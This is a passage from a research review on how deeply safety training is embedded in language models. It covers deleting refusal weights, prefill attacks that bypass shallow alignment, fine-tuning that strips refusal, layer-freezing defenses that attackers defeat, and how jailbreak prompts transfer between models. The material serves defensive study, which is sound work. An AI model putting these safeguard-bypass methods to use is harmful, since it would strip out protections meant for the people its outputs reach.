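Many of the findings are compatible. Wei's results support both sides, because the weights that matter most for refusing are also essential to ordinary tasks, while a smaller remainder can be deleted with little effect on those tasks. Li's results add that the weights in this remainder change with the data used to find them. The measured overlap also depends on the threshold for selecting weights. In Li's experiments on Llama-2-7B, enlarging SNIP's regions from 1% to 9% of the weights raised their IoU from 0.29 to 0.42, with no change to the model.

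Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety isn't linearly separable from general learning. But Wei's rank method, which is also linear, removed most refusals from Llama-2-7B, a model both teams studied, with no measured loss of accuracy. These results conflict, probably because the teams chose different directions. Wei's team started from the layer's outputs on refusals and excluded what ordinary answers use, whereas Ponkshe's team started from the largest changes in training, which may have little to do with refusal. Ponkshe's experiments are good evidence against defenses built on those largest changes, but they don't rule out a smaller component that an attacker could delete.

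Instability is also a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers, because an attacker needs only one set of weights whose deletion ends refusal, while a defender has to protect every such set and any other route to compliance. Wei and colleagues tried to protect Llama-2-7B by freezing the weights with the highest safety scores during fine-tuning on harmless data. Freezing 67% of the weights reduced attack success from 53% to 23% after fine-tuning on 10 examples, but only from 94% to 89% after 100 examples.

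These findings concern particular behaviors. Ulurmak and Kurban caution that localized refusal components suggest that some refusal is modular, not that safety as a whole is a filter attached to the model.

A low IoU could mean that the method is noisy or that the model has several interchangeable sets of safety weights. Researchers could distinguish these by deleting the region found with one dataset and measuring refusal on requests from another. Li and colleagues leave the link between overlap and behavior to future work. Orgad and colleagues ran a similar test for harmful answers, using one category of requests to find the weights and another to test the effect of deleting them, and excluded requests that belonged to both. Deleting weights found with malware requests alone also substantially reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, even though the regions for different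 harms overlapped only in part.

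## How far into an answer does safety training reach?

Researchers can also measure depth by how many tokens into an answer safety training still affects what the model writes. This matters because anyone who runs an open model can prefill its answer by writing the first tokens and letting the model continue. If safety training changed only those tokens, prefilling bypasses it.

### Three measures at each token position

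All three measures use a harmful request $x$ and a harmful answer $y$, usually written by another model. At position $k$, the aligned model and the base model both receive the request and the first $k-1$ tokens of the answer, and each assigns a probability to every possible next token $v$. The per-token KL divergence measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ:

$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}.$$

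The divergence is 0 if the two models give every token the same probability, and positive otherwise. Suppose the only possible tokens are "I" and "Sure". If the base model gives each a probability of 0.5 and the aligned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or 0.37.

Per-token suppression considers only the token that the harmful answer actually contains:

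$$\delta(k) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}) - \log \pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}).$$

A positive value means training made this token less probable. Suppose a harmful answer has two tokens. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, and the aligned model gives them 0.02 and 0.25. The suppression is log 20 = 3.00 at the first token and log 2 = 0.69 at the second. The total is 3.69, or log 40, so the aligned model is 40 times less likely than the base model to write the whole answer.

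The total doesn't show how deep the suppression goes. If the aligned model gave the tokens probabilities of 0.01 and 0.5, the total would still be 3.69, but all of it would come from the first token. An attacker who wrote that token would then face a model no safer than the base model.

The third measure is the refusal rate as a function of prefill length. The experimenter writes the first $d$ tokens of a harmful answer, lets the model continue, and counts refusals at several values of $d$. This requires no base model, but it requires a way to score the continuations.

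### Why the first few tokens change most

Qi and colleagues found that safety training is shallow, mostly changing the first few tokens of an answer. They paired 330 harmful requests with answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo and measured the KL divergence between the aligned and base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on those answers. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. They saw a similar pattern when they prefilled answers with harmful tokens. The aligned Llama's attack success rate rose from near zero without prefilling to 42.1% with five tokens and 57.0% with forty, so most of the increase came from the first five.

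Starting the base models' answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% in Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% in Gemma. A base model can already continue a refusal, so a model can pass ordinary safety tests even if safety training changed only how its answers begin.

Qi and colleagues suggest that training does little to teach models to stop once they have begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't normally start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening to penalize.

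Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on gradients. When a model trains on an example answer, the push on the correct token's logit is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's current probability for that token. The push therefore falls from 0.95 to 0.05 as $p$ rises from 0.05 to 0.95. In two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions of a refusal, so later tokens got a smaller push. Their proof assumes that this probability approaches 1, but they describe the measured values as around 0.5, where the push is still half its maximum. The argument therefore explains why training changes later tokens less, but not why it would hardly change them at all.

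If the training data causes the problem, different data should reduce it. Qi and colleagues further trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the refusal came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other behavior. After this training, the KL divergence was higher at later positions, and prefilling was much less effective.

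| Harmful tokens prefilled | Attack success, original | Attack success, after recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

These prefills closely resemble the training examples, so attacks that add an optimized suffix to the request are a more independent test. Their success rate on the same 330 requests fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. Recovery training therefore also helped against attacks it wasn't designed for, but less than it helped against prefills.

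### Suppression after curriculum training

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used suppression to compare two versions of direct preference optimization (DPO). Standard DPO trains on pairs of safe and unsafe answers in random order and measures all change against one fixed reference model. The curriculum version sorts the pairs from easy to hard and trains in three stages, and the model from each stage becomes the reference for the next. The experiments started from abliterated versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B, so the models had to learn refusal from the new training.

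They then averaged suppression over 200 held-out unsafe answers, up to token 128. Total suppression was about three times as high with the curriculum as with standard DPO. Between positions 20 and 100, the mean was 9.0 with the curriculum and 3.3 with standard DPO. The curriculum also lowered the success rate of prefilling from 41.6% to 29.1% in Llama, from 60.0% to 23.5% in Qwen and from 34.2% to 15.3% in Yi.

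The lower prefill rates are good evidence that safety reached further into the answer. The suppression figures are weaker evidence, because DPO directly optimizes something very similar. Its loss contains the term

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)},$$

where $y^-$ is the unsafe answer. If the reference is the starting model, this is exactly minus the total suppression. DPO pushes less on a pair once the gap between its safe and unsafe answers is large, and changing the reference resets the gap to zero. Three stages could therefore triple the suppression mainly by repeating the push.

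High suppression also doesn't guarantee safety. Assuming natural logarithms, a mean of 3.3 corresponds to dividing each token's probability by about 27. Standard DPO reached this level well into the answer, yet prefilling still worked 34% to 60% of the time. Training may have made the recorded wording improbable while leaving the model able to express the same harmful content in other words. The size of the increase in suppression also didn't reliably predict how much prefill success would fall. Total suppression roughly tripled in all three models, but prefill success fell by 61% of its original value in Qwen and only 30% in Llama.

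### KL curves for models that reason first

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, applied the KL measure to models that write out their reasoning before answering. Their training rewards a model for recognizing harmful intent in its reasoning, keeping both reasoning and answer free of harmful content, making the two consistent, and offering useful alternatives. They averaged the divergence at each position:

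$$\overline{D}(k) = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S_k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big),$$

where $S_k$ contains the examples whose answers have at least $k$ tokens. The curve was high and stayed high on safety data, but it was low on general data.

The general data serves as a control, because a change in the model's style everywhere would have raised both curves. But before the reinforcement learning, the models had learned a fixed pattern for harmful requests, in which they assess the request, identify the concern, justify it, refuse, and suggest something else. Learning that pattern could raise the curve on safety data alone, even if some of the new wording had no effect on safety. The set of examples also shrinks as $k$ grows, so late points on the curve describe only the longest answers.

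The team's behavioral results are more convincing. On a benchmark that scores reasoning separately from the final answer, their method raised the reasoning score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 24.6% to 77.9%. A version trained by reinforcement learning with a single safety reward gave safe final answers 98.8% of the time but scored only 27.3% on reasoning. A model can therefore give safe final answers without reasoning well about the risk.

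### What can mislead

KL divergence measures any difference from the base model, whether or not it makes the model safer. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, instructed models to write an assessment and a decision before each reply, then trained them to decide correctly. Both the trained and untrained versions diverged from the base model starting at the first token, because the instructions changed the answer's format. The untrained version had the same weights as the base model, so safety training can't explain its divergence. In tests with harmful conversations, Llama-3.1-8B was safe 59.9% of the time without the instructions, 66.3% with them, and 90.4% after training. As with chat templates, the comparison isolates the effect of training only if both versions get the same format.

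The choice of text used to compare the models also matters. *SafeSteer* (2026) contrasts token probabilities to find the tokens most relevant to safety. When it did this on answers written by the unmodified Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it selected mostly line breaks and other formatting. The paper explains that this model doesn't keep refusing deep into an answer, so its own text contains little refusal to detect there.

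A peak at the start of the curve may also come from particular words that tend to appear there. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) separates the effect of the token from that of its position by taking each token's average divergence and subtracting the average divergence at the positions where it occurs. If a token's average divergence is 2.0 and the average at its usual positions is 1.5, only 0.5 is specific to the token.

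Prefilling avoids these problems because it tests behavior, but the result depends on the prefix. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) started every answer with the same sentence, announcing that the requested answer follows. They compared ordinary safety fine-tuning with training on answers from a consistently kind and honest character. In Gemma2-2B, the prefix raised average attack success from 6.5% to 65.1% after ordinary training and from 1.1% to 23.3% after character training. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, attack success with the prefix was higher after character training (28.6%) than after ordinary training (17.2%).

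An attacker who can change the prefix will often do better than one who uses a single fixed sentence. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found near-perfect success against most models when every prefill strategy was available. A low success rate with a fixed prefix is therefore only a lower bound on what prefilling can achieve. Lyu and colleagues argue that depth is only part of the problem, because harmful text can follow a safe opening.

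### Does depth in tokens protect against fine-tuning?

Qi and colleagues argue that shallow safety also explains why fine-tuning removes refusal so quickly. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, attack success rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps, and the model's probabilities changed most at the first few tokens. With a strong limit on how much the probabilities could change at the first five tokens and a weak limit afterward, attack success after the full training was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without limits. A weak limit at every position left it at 86.2%, so nearly all of the reduction came from the strong limit on the first five tokens.

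Results on harmless data are less clear, because the limited version also increased the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. After training on dialogue summaries, attack success was 23.4% with neither change, 23.1% with only the token limits, 3.8% with only the gradual increase and 3.2% with both. Nearly all the benefit on that dataset came from the gradual increase in learning rate.

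They also fine-tuned the model that had received recovery training. The table gives attack success on plain harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning, without token limits or a gradual start.

| Fine-tuning data | Original model | With recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
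| 100 examples of total obedience | 79.5% | 53.9% |

Recovery training helped in every case, although more than half of the attacks still succeeded after either kind of malicious fine-tuning. But testing with plain requests doesn't show whether the model could still recover from a harmful opening.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested this with much longer prefills. They fine-tuned a GPT model to write harmful answers, which averaged over 3,500 tokens, and used up to the first 2,500 tokens as prefills. They searched the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases. With 25 tokens prefilled, the refusal rate on one set of requests fell from about 100% to below 10% in models such as gpt-oss, while Claude Sonnet 4's rate fell below 25% at 100 tokens. After 500 harmful tokens, a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to refuse in the middle of an answer refused 47% to 61% of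 requests, depending on the dataset, while the ordinary version refused at most 1.3%.

These refusal rates come from a phrase search, so they can't be converted into attack success rates, and they exclude any refusal after token 50. At the longest prefills, the attacker has already written much of the harmful answer, so a refusal there shows that the model can still recognize and stop harmful text but doesn't show that it prevented much harm.

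Harmless fine-tuning quickly removed most of the extra depth. After 50 steps of LoRA training on Alpaca's ordinary instructions, the specially trained Gemma's refusal rate with 100 prefilled tokens fell from 90% to 10%. Zhang and colleagues also inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn into the middle of the answer and trained a linear probe on the activations there. After 1,000 steps of the same kind of fine-tuning, the probe still flagged over 99% of answers with 100 harmful tokens prefilled. As in the earlier probing experiments, harm could still be detected from the activations after the model had stopped refusing.

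Safety behavior can be deep in tokens without being resistant to weight changes, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. A model that can refuse after 5, 100 or 1,000 tokens may rely on the same safeguard each time, so one change to the weights could disable refusal at all three lengths. In the hypothetical 40-layer model, suppose every layer added its unit at every position, so that prefilling no longer worked. Retraining the last layer to add −25 would still lower the total to 14 at every position, and the model would comply throughout.

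This is compatible with the finding that recovery training made refusal of plain requests last longer. Harmless fine-tuning may erase a newly learned ability to stop midway while leaving the more practiced refusal at the start largely intact. But the two studies used different models and fine-tuning data, which may also explain the difference. An experimenter could test this by measuring refusal at several prefill lengths, including zero, before and after fine-tuning the same model.

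## Does locating safety in certain layers show where it can be broken or protected?

Probes, weight scores and weight transplants have each led researchers to particular layers. If refusal depends on certain layers, a company that lets customers fine-tune its model could defend refusal by freezing those layers during training. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a few consecutive layers in the middle of an aligned model are crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones, and the defense based on this finding freezes them during fine-tuning. The exact boundaries of these layers have been hard to reproduce. The defense also depends on the broader assumption that refusal can be protected where experimenters find it. Lee and colleagues tested this assumption on six models, and it failed in all of them once the attacker had 100 harmful examples.

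### Patching a compromised model

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a network into another to see whether a behavior transfers with them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that copying from a working run into a broken one tests whether the copied activations are enough to restore the behavior, while copying in the other direction tests whether the overwritten activations were necessary. The two tests can give different results. If either of two layers can trigger refusal by itself, restoring one of them in a broken model brings refusal back, but damaging one of them in a working model changes nothing. If refusal needs both layers, damaging one is enough to stop it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

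Lee and colleagues patched from an aligned model into a copy that they had fine-tuned on harmful examples. Both networks process the same tokens. At a chosen layer, the experimenters replace the compromised model's residual stream with the aligned model's, at every position in the prompt and again at each token of the answer. The compromised model's remaining layers then pick the next token, which goes to both networks. If $R(\ell)$ is the refusal rate with a patch at layer $\ell$, the transition depth is

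$$\ell^* = \min\{\ell : R(\ell) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,R_{\text{ceiling}}\},$$

where the ceiling is the refusal rate with a patch at the last layer.

The residual stream at layer $\ell$ contains everything that earlier layers have added, so the patch undoes the damage in all of them. The patched network behaves like one with the aligned model's weights up to layer $\ell$ and the compromised model's weights above it. The transition depth is the lowest tested layer at which patching makes the network mostly refuse again.

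Freezing the layers up to the transition depth might not preserve refusal, as the hypothetical 40-layer model shows. Each layer adds 1 unit toward refusal, and the model refuses if the total exceeds 20. Suppose an attacker trains every layer to add only 0.4, for a total of 16. A patch at layer 6 gives 6 + 34 × 0.4 = 19.6, and a patch at layer 7 gives 7 + 33 × 0.4 = 20.2, so the transition depth is 7. The developer now freezes layers 1 to 7, and the attacker trains again. Lowering each of the other 33 layers to 0.3 brings the total to 16.9, so the model complies, and its transition depth is now 12. Both measurements are correct, but layer 7 was the transition depth only for the first attack. Patching keeps the attacker's existing changes to the upper layers, and after a freeze the attacker can choose new ones.

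### Freezing the layers below the transition

The six models came from four families. Lee and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune each model's attention weights on 5 to 100 harmful examples, with three random seeds per setting. Refusal returned abruptly as they moved the patch up the network. With 100 examples, this transition occurred on average 47% to 53% of the way up in four models, 65% in Qwen2.5-14B and 81% in Yi-1.5-9B. They patched only eight layers per model in this sweep, so these figures are accurate to within three to five layers.

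In a control on Llama-3.1-8B, the amount of refusal restored depended on which prompt the copied activations came from. Activations from a harmless prompt restored refusal on at most 10% of requests. In the middle layers, activations from a different harmful prompt restored about half as much refusal as those from the same prompt.

They then repeated the attack with every layer frozen up to roughly the transition depth. Freezing layers anywhere in the network leaves an attacker fewer weights to train, which might weaken the attack, so they also ran a matched freeze as a control, freezing the same number of layers at the top of the network instead. The table gives ranges over the three seeds after training on 100 harmful examples.

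| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal before attack | Refusal, lower layers frozen | Unsafe answers, no freeze | Unsafe, lower layers frozen | Unsafe, matched freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 92–96% | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 16 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
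| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 97–99% | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 91–93% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

Freezing the lower layers left refusal no higher than after an attack on the whole network, but it made answers less harmful in every model, as measured by the harm score. The matched freeze had little effect outside Qwen, so the position of the frozen layers matters. Across the six models, the share of answers that contained no refusal phrase but that the classifier rated safe rose from 7% to 30%. Nearly all of these answers were fluent, and two-thirds included a legal or ethical warning, so the freeze preserved some of the tendency to object even without explicit refusal.

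The safety-layer defense also failed when Lee and colleagues used full fine-tuning instead of LoRA and froze the exact layers its developers had chosen. They tested the four models for which the developers had published those layers. Refusal ended at 0% to 19%, not clearly better than when they froze an equally wide band higher up. The developers had tested the defense on ordinary instructions and backdoor data, so their results may still hold for that kind of fine-tuning.

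Patching the newly attacked models showed where refusal could now be restored. Llama's layers are numbered from 0 to 31 here.

| Layers frozen in Llama-3.1-8B | Transition depth after the attack |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| 0–5 | 15 |
| 0–11 | 15 or 18 |
| 0–17 | 27 or 28 |
| 0–23 | 29 or 30 |
| 0–27 | 30 or above |

Some of this shift is automatic, because freezing layers 0 to 17 leaves the aligned and compromised models identical through layer 17. Patching those layers therefore does nothing, and the transition has to come later. It could have come as early as layer 18, but patches at layers 18, 21 and 24 restored almost no refusal. In the other five models, the transition moved to two to nine layers above the frozen ones.

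Patching in the opposite direction supports the new location. When Lee and colleagues copied activations from the restricted attack into the aligned Llama at layer 28, the refusal rate fell from at least 93% to zero. With activations from a harmlessly fine-tuned model, it was 78% to 85%.

### When freezing helps

The same freeze worked against smaller attacks. With five harmful examples, Llama still refused 91% to 96% of requests when its lower layers were frozen, compared with 16% to 24% under the matched freeze and at most 5% with no freeze. Llama's protection held at ten examples but was gone by 25. OLMo-2-7B kept nearly all of its refusal at 25 examples, while Tulu and Qwen kept part of theirs. Yi also resisted a small attack, but the matched freeze worked almost as well, so this doesn't show that freezing the lower layers in particular helped. The small attacks failed on OLMo-2-13B even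 without a freeze, so they couldn't test whether freezing protects it.

A company is more likely to see harmful examples mixed into ordinary data. When 5 of 100 examples were harmful, the frozen Llama refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests and still learned the ordinary task. With 15 harmful examples, it refused only 8% to 14%. Freezing could therefore protect a customer whose data contains a few harmful examples by accident, but an attacker could defeat it by adding more.

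When Lee and colleagues froze all but the last one or two layers, training on 100 harmful examples still cut refusal to 13% or less in four of the six models. The two OLMo models were more resistant. With two trainable layers, refusal stayed at 33% to 50% in OLMo-2-7B and 71% to 78% in OLMo-2-13B. With one, it stayed at 66% to 73% and 90% to 96%, respectively. Refusal was lower when the trainable layers were at the bottom of the network instead, so this resistance isn't just due to the small number of trainable weights. But freezing so many layers might also prevent customers from teaching the model anything useful, and the study tested task learning only on Llama with 18 frozen layers.

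An attacker confined to the bottom four layers cut refusal to 32% or less in all six models. A defense that freezes only a band of middle layers leaves the bottom four open to this attack.

Lee and colleagues also tried repairing a model by removing the largest components of the harmful weight change, which worked on four models but failed on Llama against an attacker who knew about the repair. They propose five checks for defenses based on a location:

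1. Test against an attacker who knows how the defense works.
2. Report a range of attack sizes, since the Llama freeze holds at five examples and fails at 100.
3. Measure refusal of harmless requests. One attempted repair of Qwen restored refusal of harmful requests to 98%, but the model also refused 66% of harmless ones.
4. Compare the defense with a matched control. Against attackers who had adapted to the repair, one more elaborate method did no better than shrinking the whole weight change by the same amount.
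5. Give the defender a way to notice failure. A detector built for this purpose caught only 3 of 14 failed repairs.

These checks would also improve many of the experiments in earlier sections. The evidence for them comes from one harmful dataset and at most 100 harmful examples, though freezing would presumably do worse against a larger attack.

### Refusal at the output, or in the middle?

Guo and colleagues locate the failure at the very end of the network. They compared an aligned Llama with a copy fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, and patched only the position from which the model picks the first token of its answer. Their outcome was the refusal margin $m$, the highest logit of any refusal token minus the highest logit of any compliance token. The effect of a patch at layer $\ell$ is

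$$\text{Effect}(\ell) = \frac{m^{(\ell)} - m_{\text{damaged}}}{m_{\text{aligned}} - m_{\text{damaged}}}.$$

If the margin is −2 in the damaged model and 6 in the aligned one, a patch that raises it to 2 has an effect of 0.5. Patching the final layer restored 96.9% of the margin, and the reverse patch made the aligned model's margin negative. Guo and colleagues conclude that the final layer's computation is the main cause of the change in behavior.

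The 96.9% doesn't support that conclusion. Only the output stage comes after the final layer, so a patch at that layer supplies almost everything that determines the first token. Its effect would be close to 100% wherever the damage had occurred, and Lee and colleagues use a last-layer patch only as their ceiling. The increase in the effect from layer to layer is more informative, but patching a single position favors late layers. The earlier the patch, the more layers remain that can bring in damaged information from other positions through attention.

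Guo and colleagues found separate evidence in the weights. They measured sharpness, which is how much a model's output probabilities change when its weights are shifted slightly in the worst direction. In the final layer's MLP output matrix, fine-tuning on harmless data raised sharpness 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions. In the middle layers, sharpness for refusals fell. They infer that the link between recognizing harm and refusing breaks in the late layers, which route what the model has recognized to its output.

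This output-routing account is plausible for harmless fine-tuning, although increased sensitivity in a layer doesn't prove that the failure happened there. Restoring only the final layer's aligned weights would test the account more directly. It can't explain every attack, because training on harmful examples ended refusal in Lee's experiments even when the upper layers were frozen.

*Localizing Safety Alignment* transplanted aligned weights into unaligned models, and its results point to the middle of the network instead. The largest test used 100 harmful requests that the aligned model refused and the unaligned one answered. Transplanting all the MLP weights produced 61 refusals, and transplanting all the attention weights produced 8. Among groups of four layers, the MLP weights of layers 8 to 11 were the most effective, but on their own they produced only 13 refusals.

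The gains from adding groups were also uneven. In the best order found, adding the first six of the seven groups one at a time gave 13, 29, 42, 52, 54 and 64 refusals, and adding the seventh lowered the count to 61. In the smaller tests, layers 8 to 11 ranked first in all six searches over models and datasets, but in two of those searches they did so only on a tie-break, and in one of those two no single group had produced any refusals.

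These results seem to put refusal in three different places, but the interventions answer different questions.

| Intervention | Question it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patch every position, Lee and colleagues | How far up must the damage be undone before refusal returns? | About halfway up in four models, higher in two |
| Patch the first answer position, Guo and colleagues | At which layer does the aligned state settle how the answer starts? | Mostly the final layer |
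| Transplant weights, *Localizing Safety Alignment* | Which weights bring refusal to a model without it? | MLP weights, with layers 8–11 the strongest group |
| Freeze layers and attack again, Lee and colleagues | Where can an attacker end refusal? | Almost anywhere, given enough examples |

Different methods can locate safety in different parts of a network and all be right. MLP weights may carry most of the refusal that transfers to another model, yet Lee and colleagues removed refusal by changing only attention weights, perhaps because the MLP blocks no longer received the signals they depend on. Tracing the refusal direction gives yet another result. In the aligned models that Lee and colleagues examined, deleting this direction at the final layer alone ended refusal, but the last layer to write it was above the transition depth in two models and below it in two others.

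### Finding a fact and editing it

Researchers studying factual knowledge had already found that locating a behavior in a model does not necessarily show where to change it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the subject of a prompt such as "Paris is located in", copied back the original activations at a few neighboring layers, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. They then edited one layer at a time to make the model give a false answer.

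Hase and colleagues found that the strength of tracing effects at a layer barely predicted how well edits worked there. At layer 6, the standard choice for their main editing method, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. With other editing methods and tasks, including erasing the fact, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information accumulated at others, so many layers could store a fact even if only some do.

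A successful edit is also weak evidence of location. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) used probes to choose 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads as the likely site of truthfulness. With a simple steering method, editing these heads worked much better than editing random ones. When they optimized the edits, random heads often did as well. They also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and 5 of these edits worked as well as fine-tuning across all the heads. An experimenter who tried only one of those 5 heads could have concluded that truthfulness was located there.

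Knowing which layers to target can still be useful. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) trained models that process images and text to forget particular identities. Training only the MLP layers with the strongest tracing effects caused substantial forgetting with little other loss, while training random layers caused forgetting only as other knowledge collapsed. Attention layers also had a strong tracing effect, but training them caused almost no forgetting. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) located the layers where five models select a plus or minus sign in mathematics, but the success rate of the same intervention at those layers ranged from 4% to 93%.

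### What a transition depth establishes

A transition depth describes one finished attack. Undoing the attacker's changes up to that layer is enough to restore refusal on the tested prompts, so the changes above it don't end refusal by themselves, though they may still contribute when the lower layers are damaged too. This can help explain how a particular fine-tuning run broke a model, but predicting whether freezing layers will protect it requires freezing them and letting an informed attacker train again.

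The depth also does not measure how deeply safety is embedded in the aligned model, because it changes with the attack. In Llama-3.1-8B, the depth averaged 38% of the way up the network after training on 5 harmful examples and 53% after training on 100, although the aligned model was the same.

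## Does success with one attack predict success with another?

The layers that seemed to matter for refusal changed with the attack. A robustness score can also depend on the attack, since a model that survives one may fail under another. Researchers use "transfer" to mean either attack transfer, in which a prompt or perturbation built on one model also works on another, or shared vulnerability, in which models that break easily under one attack also break easily under a different one.

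Attack transfer suggests that two models share a weakness, and shared vulnerability suggests that one property governs resistance to several attacks, but neither shows whether safety is concentrated or diffuse inside the network. Suppose the hypothetical 40-layer model comes in two versions, whose layers each add 1 or 1.5 units toward refusal, for totals of 40 and 60. Both refuse when the total is above 20. A suffix has to cancel 20 units in the weaker version and 40 in the stronger one. An attacker who retrains only the last layer has to make it add −19 units in the weaker version and −38.5 in the stronger one. The stronger version resists both attacks better because both work against the same total, and the pattern would be almost identical if a single layer supplied all the units. Prefilling breaks both versions equally, since neither adds anything after the first token.

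### Building a transfer matrix

A transfer matrix has a row for each source model, on which the attacker builds prompts, and a column for each target model. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), each cell gives the share of successful jailbreaks that carry over from model $i$ to model $j$:

$$TR_{ij} = \frac{\text{number of prompts that succeed on both } i \text{ and } j}{\text{number of prompts that succeed on } i}.$$

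Suppose that, out of 100 prompts, 50 work on a weak model, 20 work on a robust one, and 10 work on both. The transfer rate is 10/50, or 0.2, from the weak model to the robust one, and 10/20, or 0.5, in the other direction. Both rates are based on the same ten prompts, so they can differ just because one model is harder to break than the other.

Attack transfer was asymmetric in the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), where people hid instructions in material that AI agents read. Attacks that had beaten robust models worked on many others, while those that had beaten weak models worked mainly on other weak models.

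The matrix also depends on the attack method. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) uses a model's gradients to choose the tokens of a suffix. In the draft-model study, GCG prompts seemed to carry over more widely than AutoDAN prompts.

Models from the same family don't always share the most weaknesses. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports a strong family effect for GCG suffixes built on Qwen3-4B. Suffixes meant to work across tasks succeeded 47.5% of the time on that model and 36.0% on Qwen3-32B, but only 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and under 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *JailBound* (2026), however, prompts built on Qwen2.5-14B had a higher average success rate on Llama-3.2-1B (50.2%) than on Qwen2.5-0.5B (35.5%).

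A high cell can mean that the source's attacks are strong everywhere, that the target is weak to everything, or that the two models share some specific property. To tell these explanations apart, we need to compare the cell with the rest of its row and column, and with the target's response to requests made without an attack.

### Do similar representations predict transfer?

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested whether models that represent prompts similarly also fail on the same jailbreaks. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten answers to each prompt from each of 20 models. For each pair of models, they treated one as the source and the other as the target. A prompt's strength was the average StrongREJECT score of the source model's answers, and the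 prompt succeeded on the target if that model's highest-scoring answer scored at least 0.5. They measured how well strength predicted success using AUROC, and averaged the results from both directions.

Similarity between two models was measured on 10,000 harmless prompts. In each model, every prompt was linked to the 100 others with the closest activations. The similarity is the intersection over union of the two models' links. If the models share 50 of every 100 neighbors, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33.

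No pair of highly similar models had a low AUROC, although some dissimilar pairs had a high one. Similarity and AUROC were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters. But Angell and colleagues didn't use any of the source models to build these prompts. Some strategies may work on most models, which would raise AUROC between models with no special relationship.

Another experiment increased similarity deliberately, by training one model on another's answers to harmless instructions. Training Qwen2.5-14B on Gemma-2-27B's answers raised their similarity from 0.28 to 0.42, and jailbreaks that were strong on the trained model then worked better on Gemma. The other two pairs showed the same pattern. This is better evidence than the correlation, but similarity leveled off early while transfer kept improving, so something else the trained model learned probably mattered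 too.

Attacks can also transfer less well between more similar models. Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, compared CKA on harmful prompts with the success of transferred GCG suffixes. The rank correlation was +0.91 within model families but −0.34 between them, and the correlations for three other similarity measures also changed sign. The team still treats shared geometry as the likely cause of transfer. The within-family result supports that, but the reversal suggests that differences between families, such as how vulnerable the targets are to attacks in general, can outweigh similarity.

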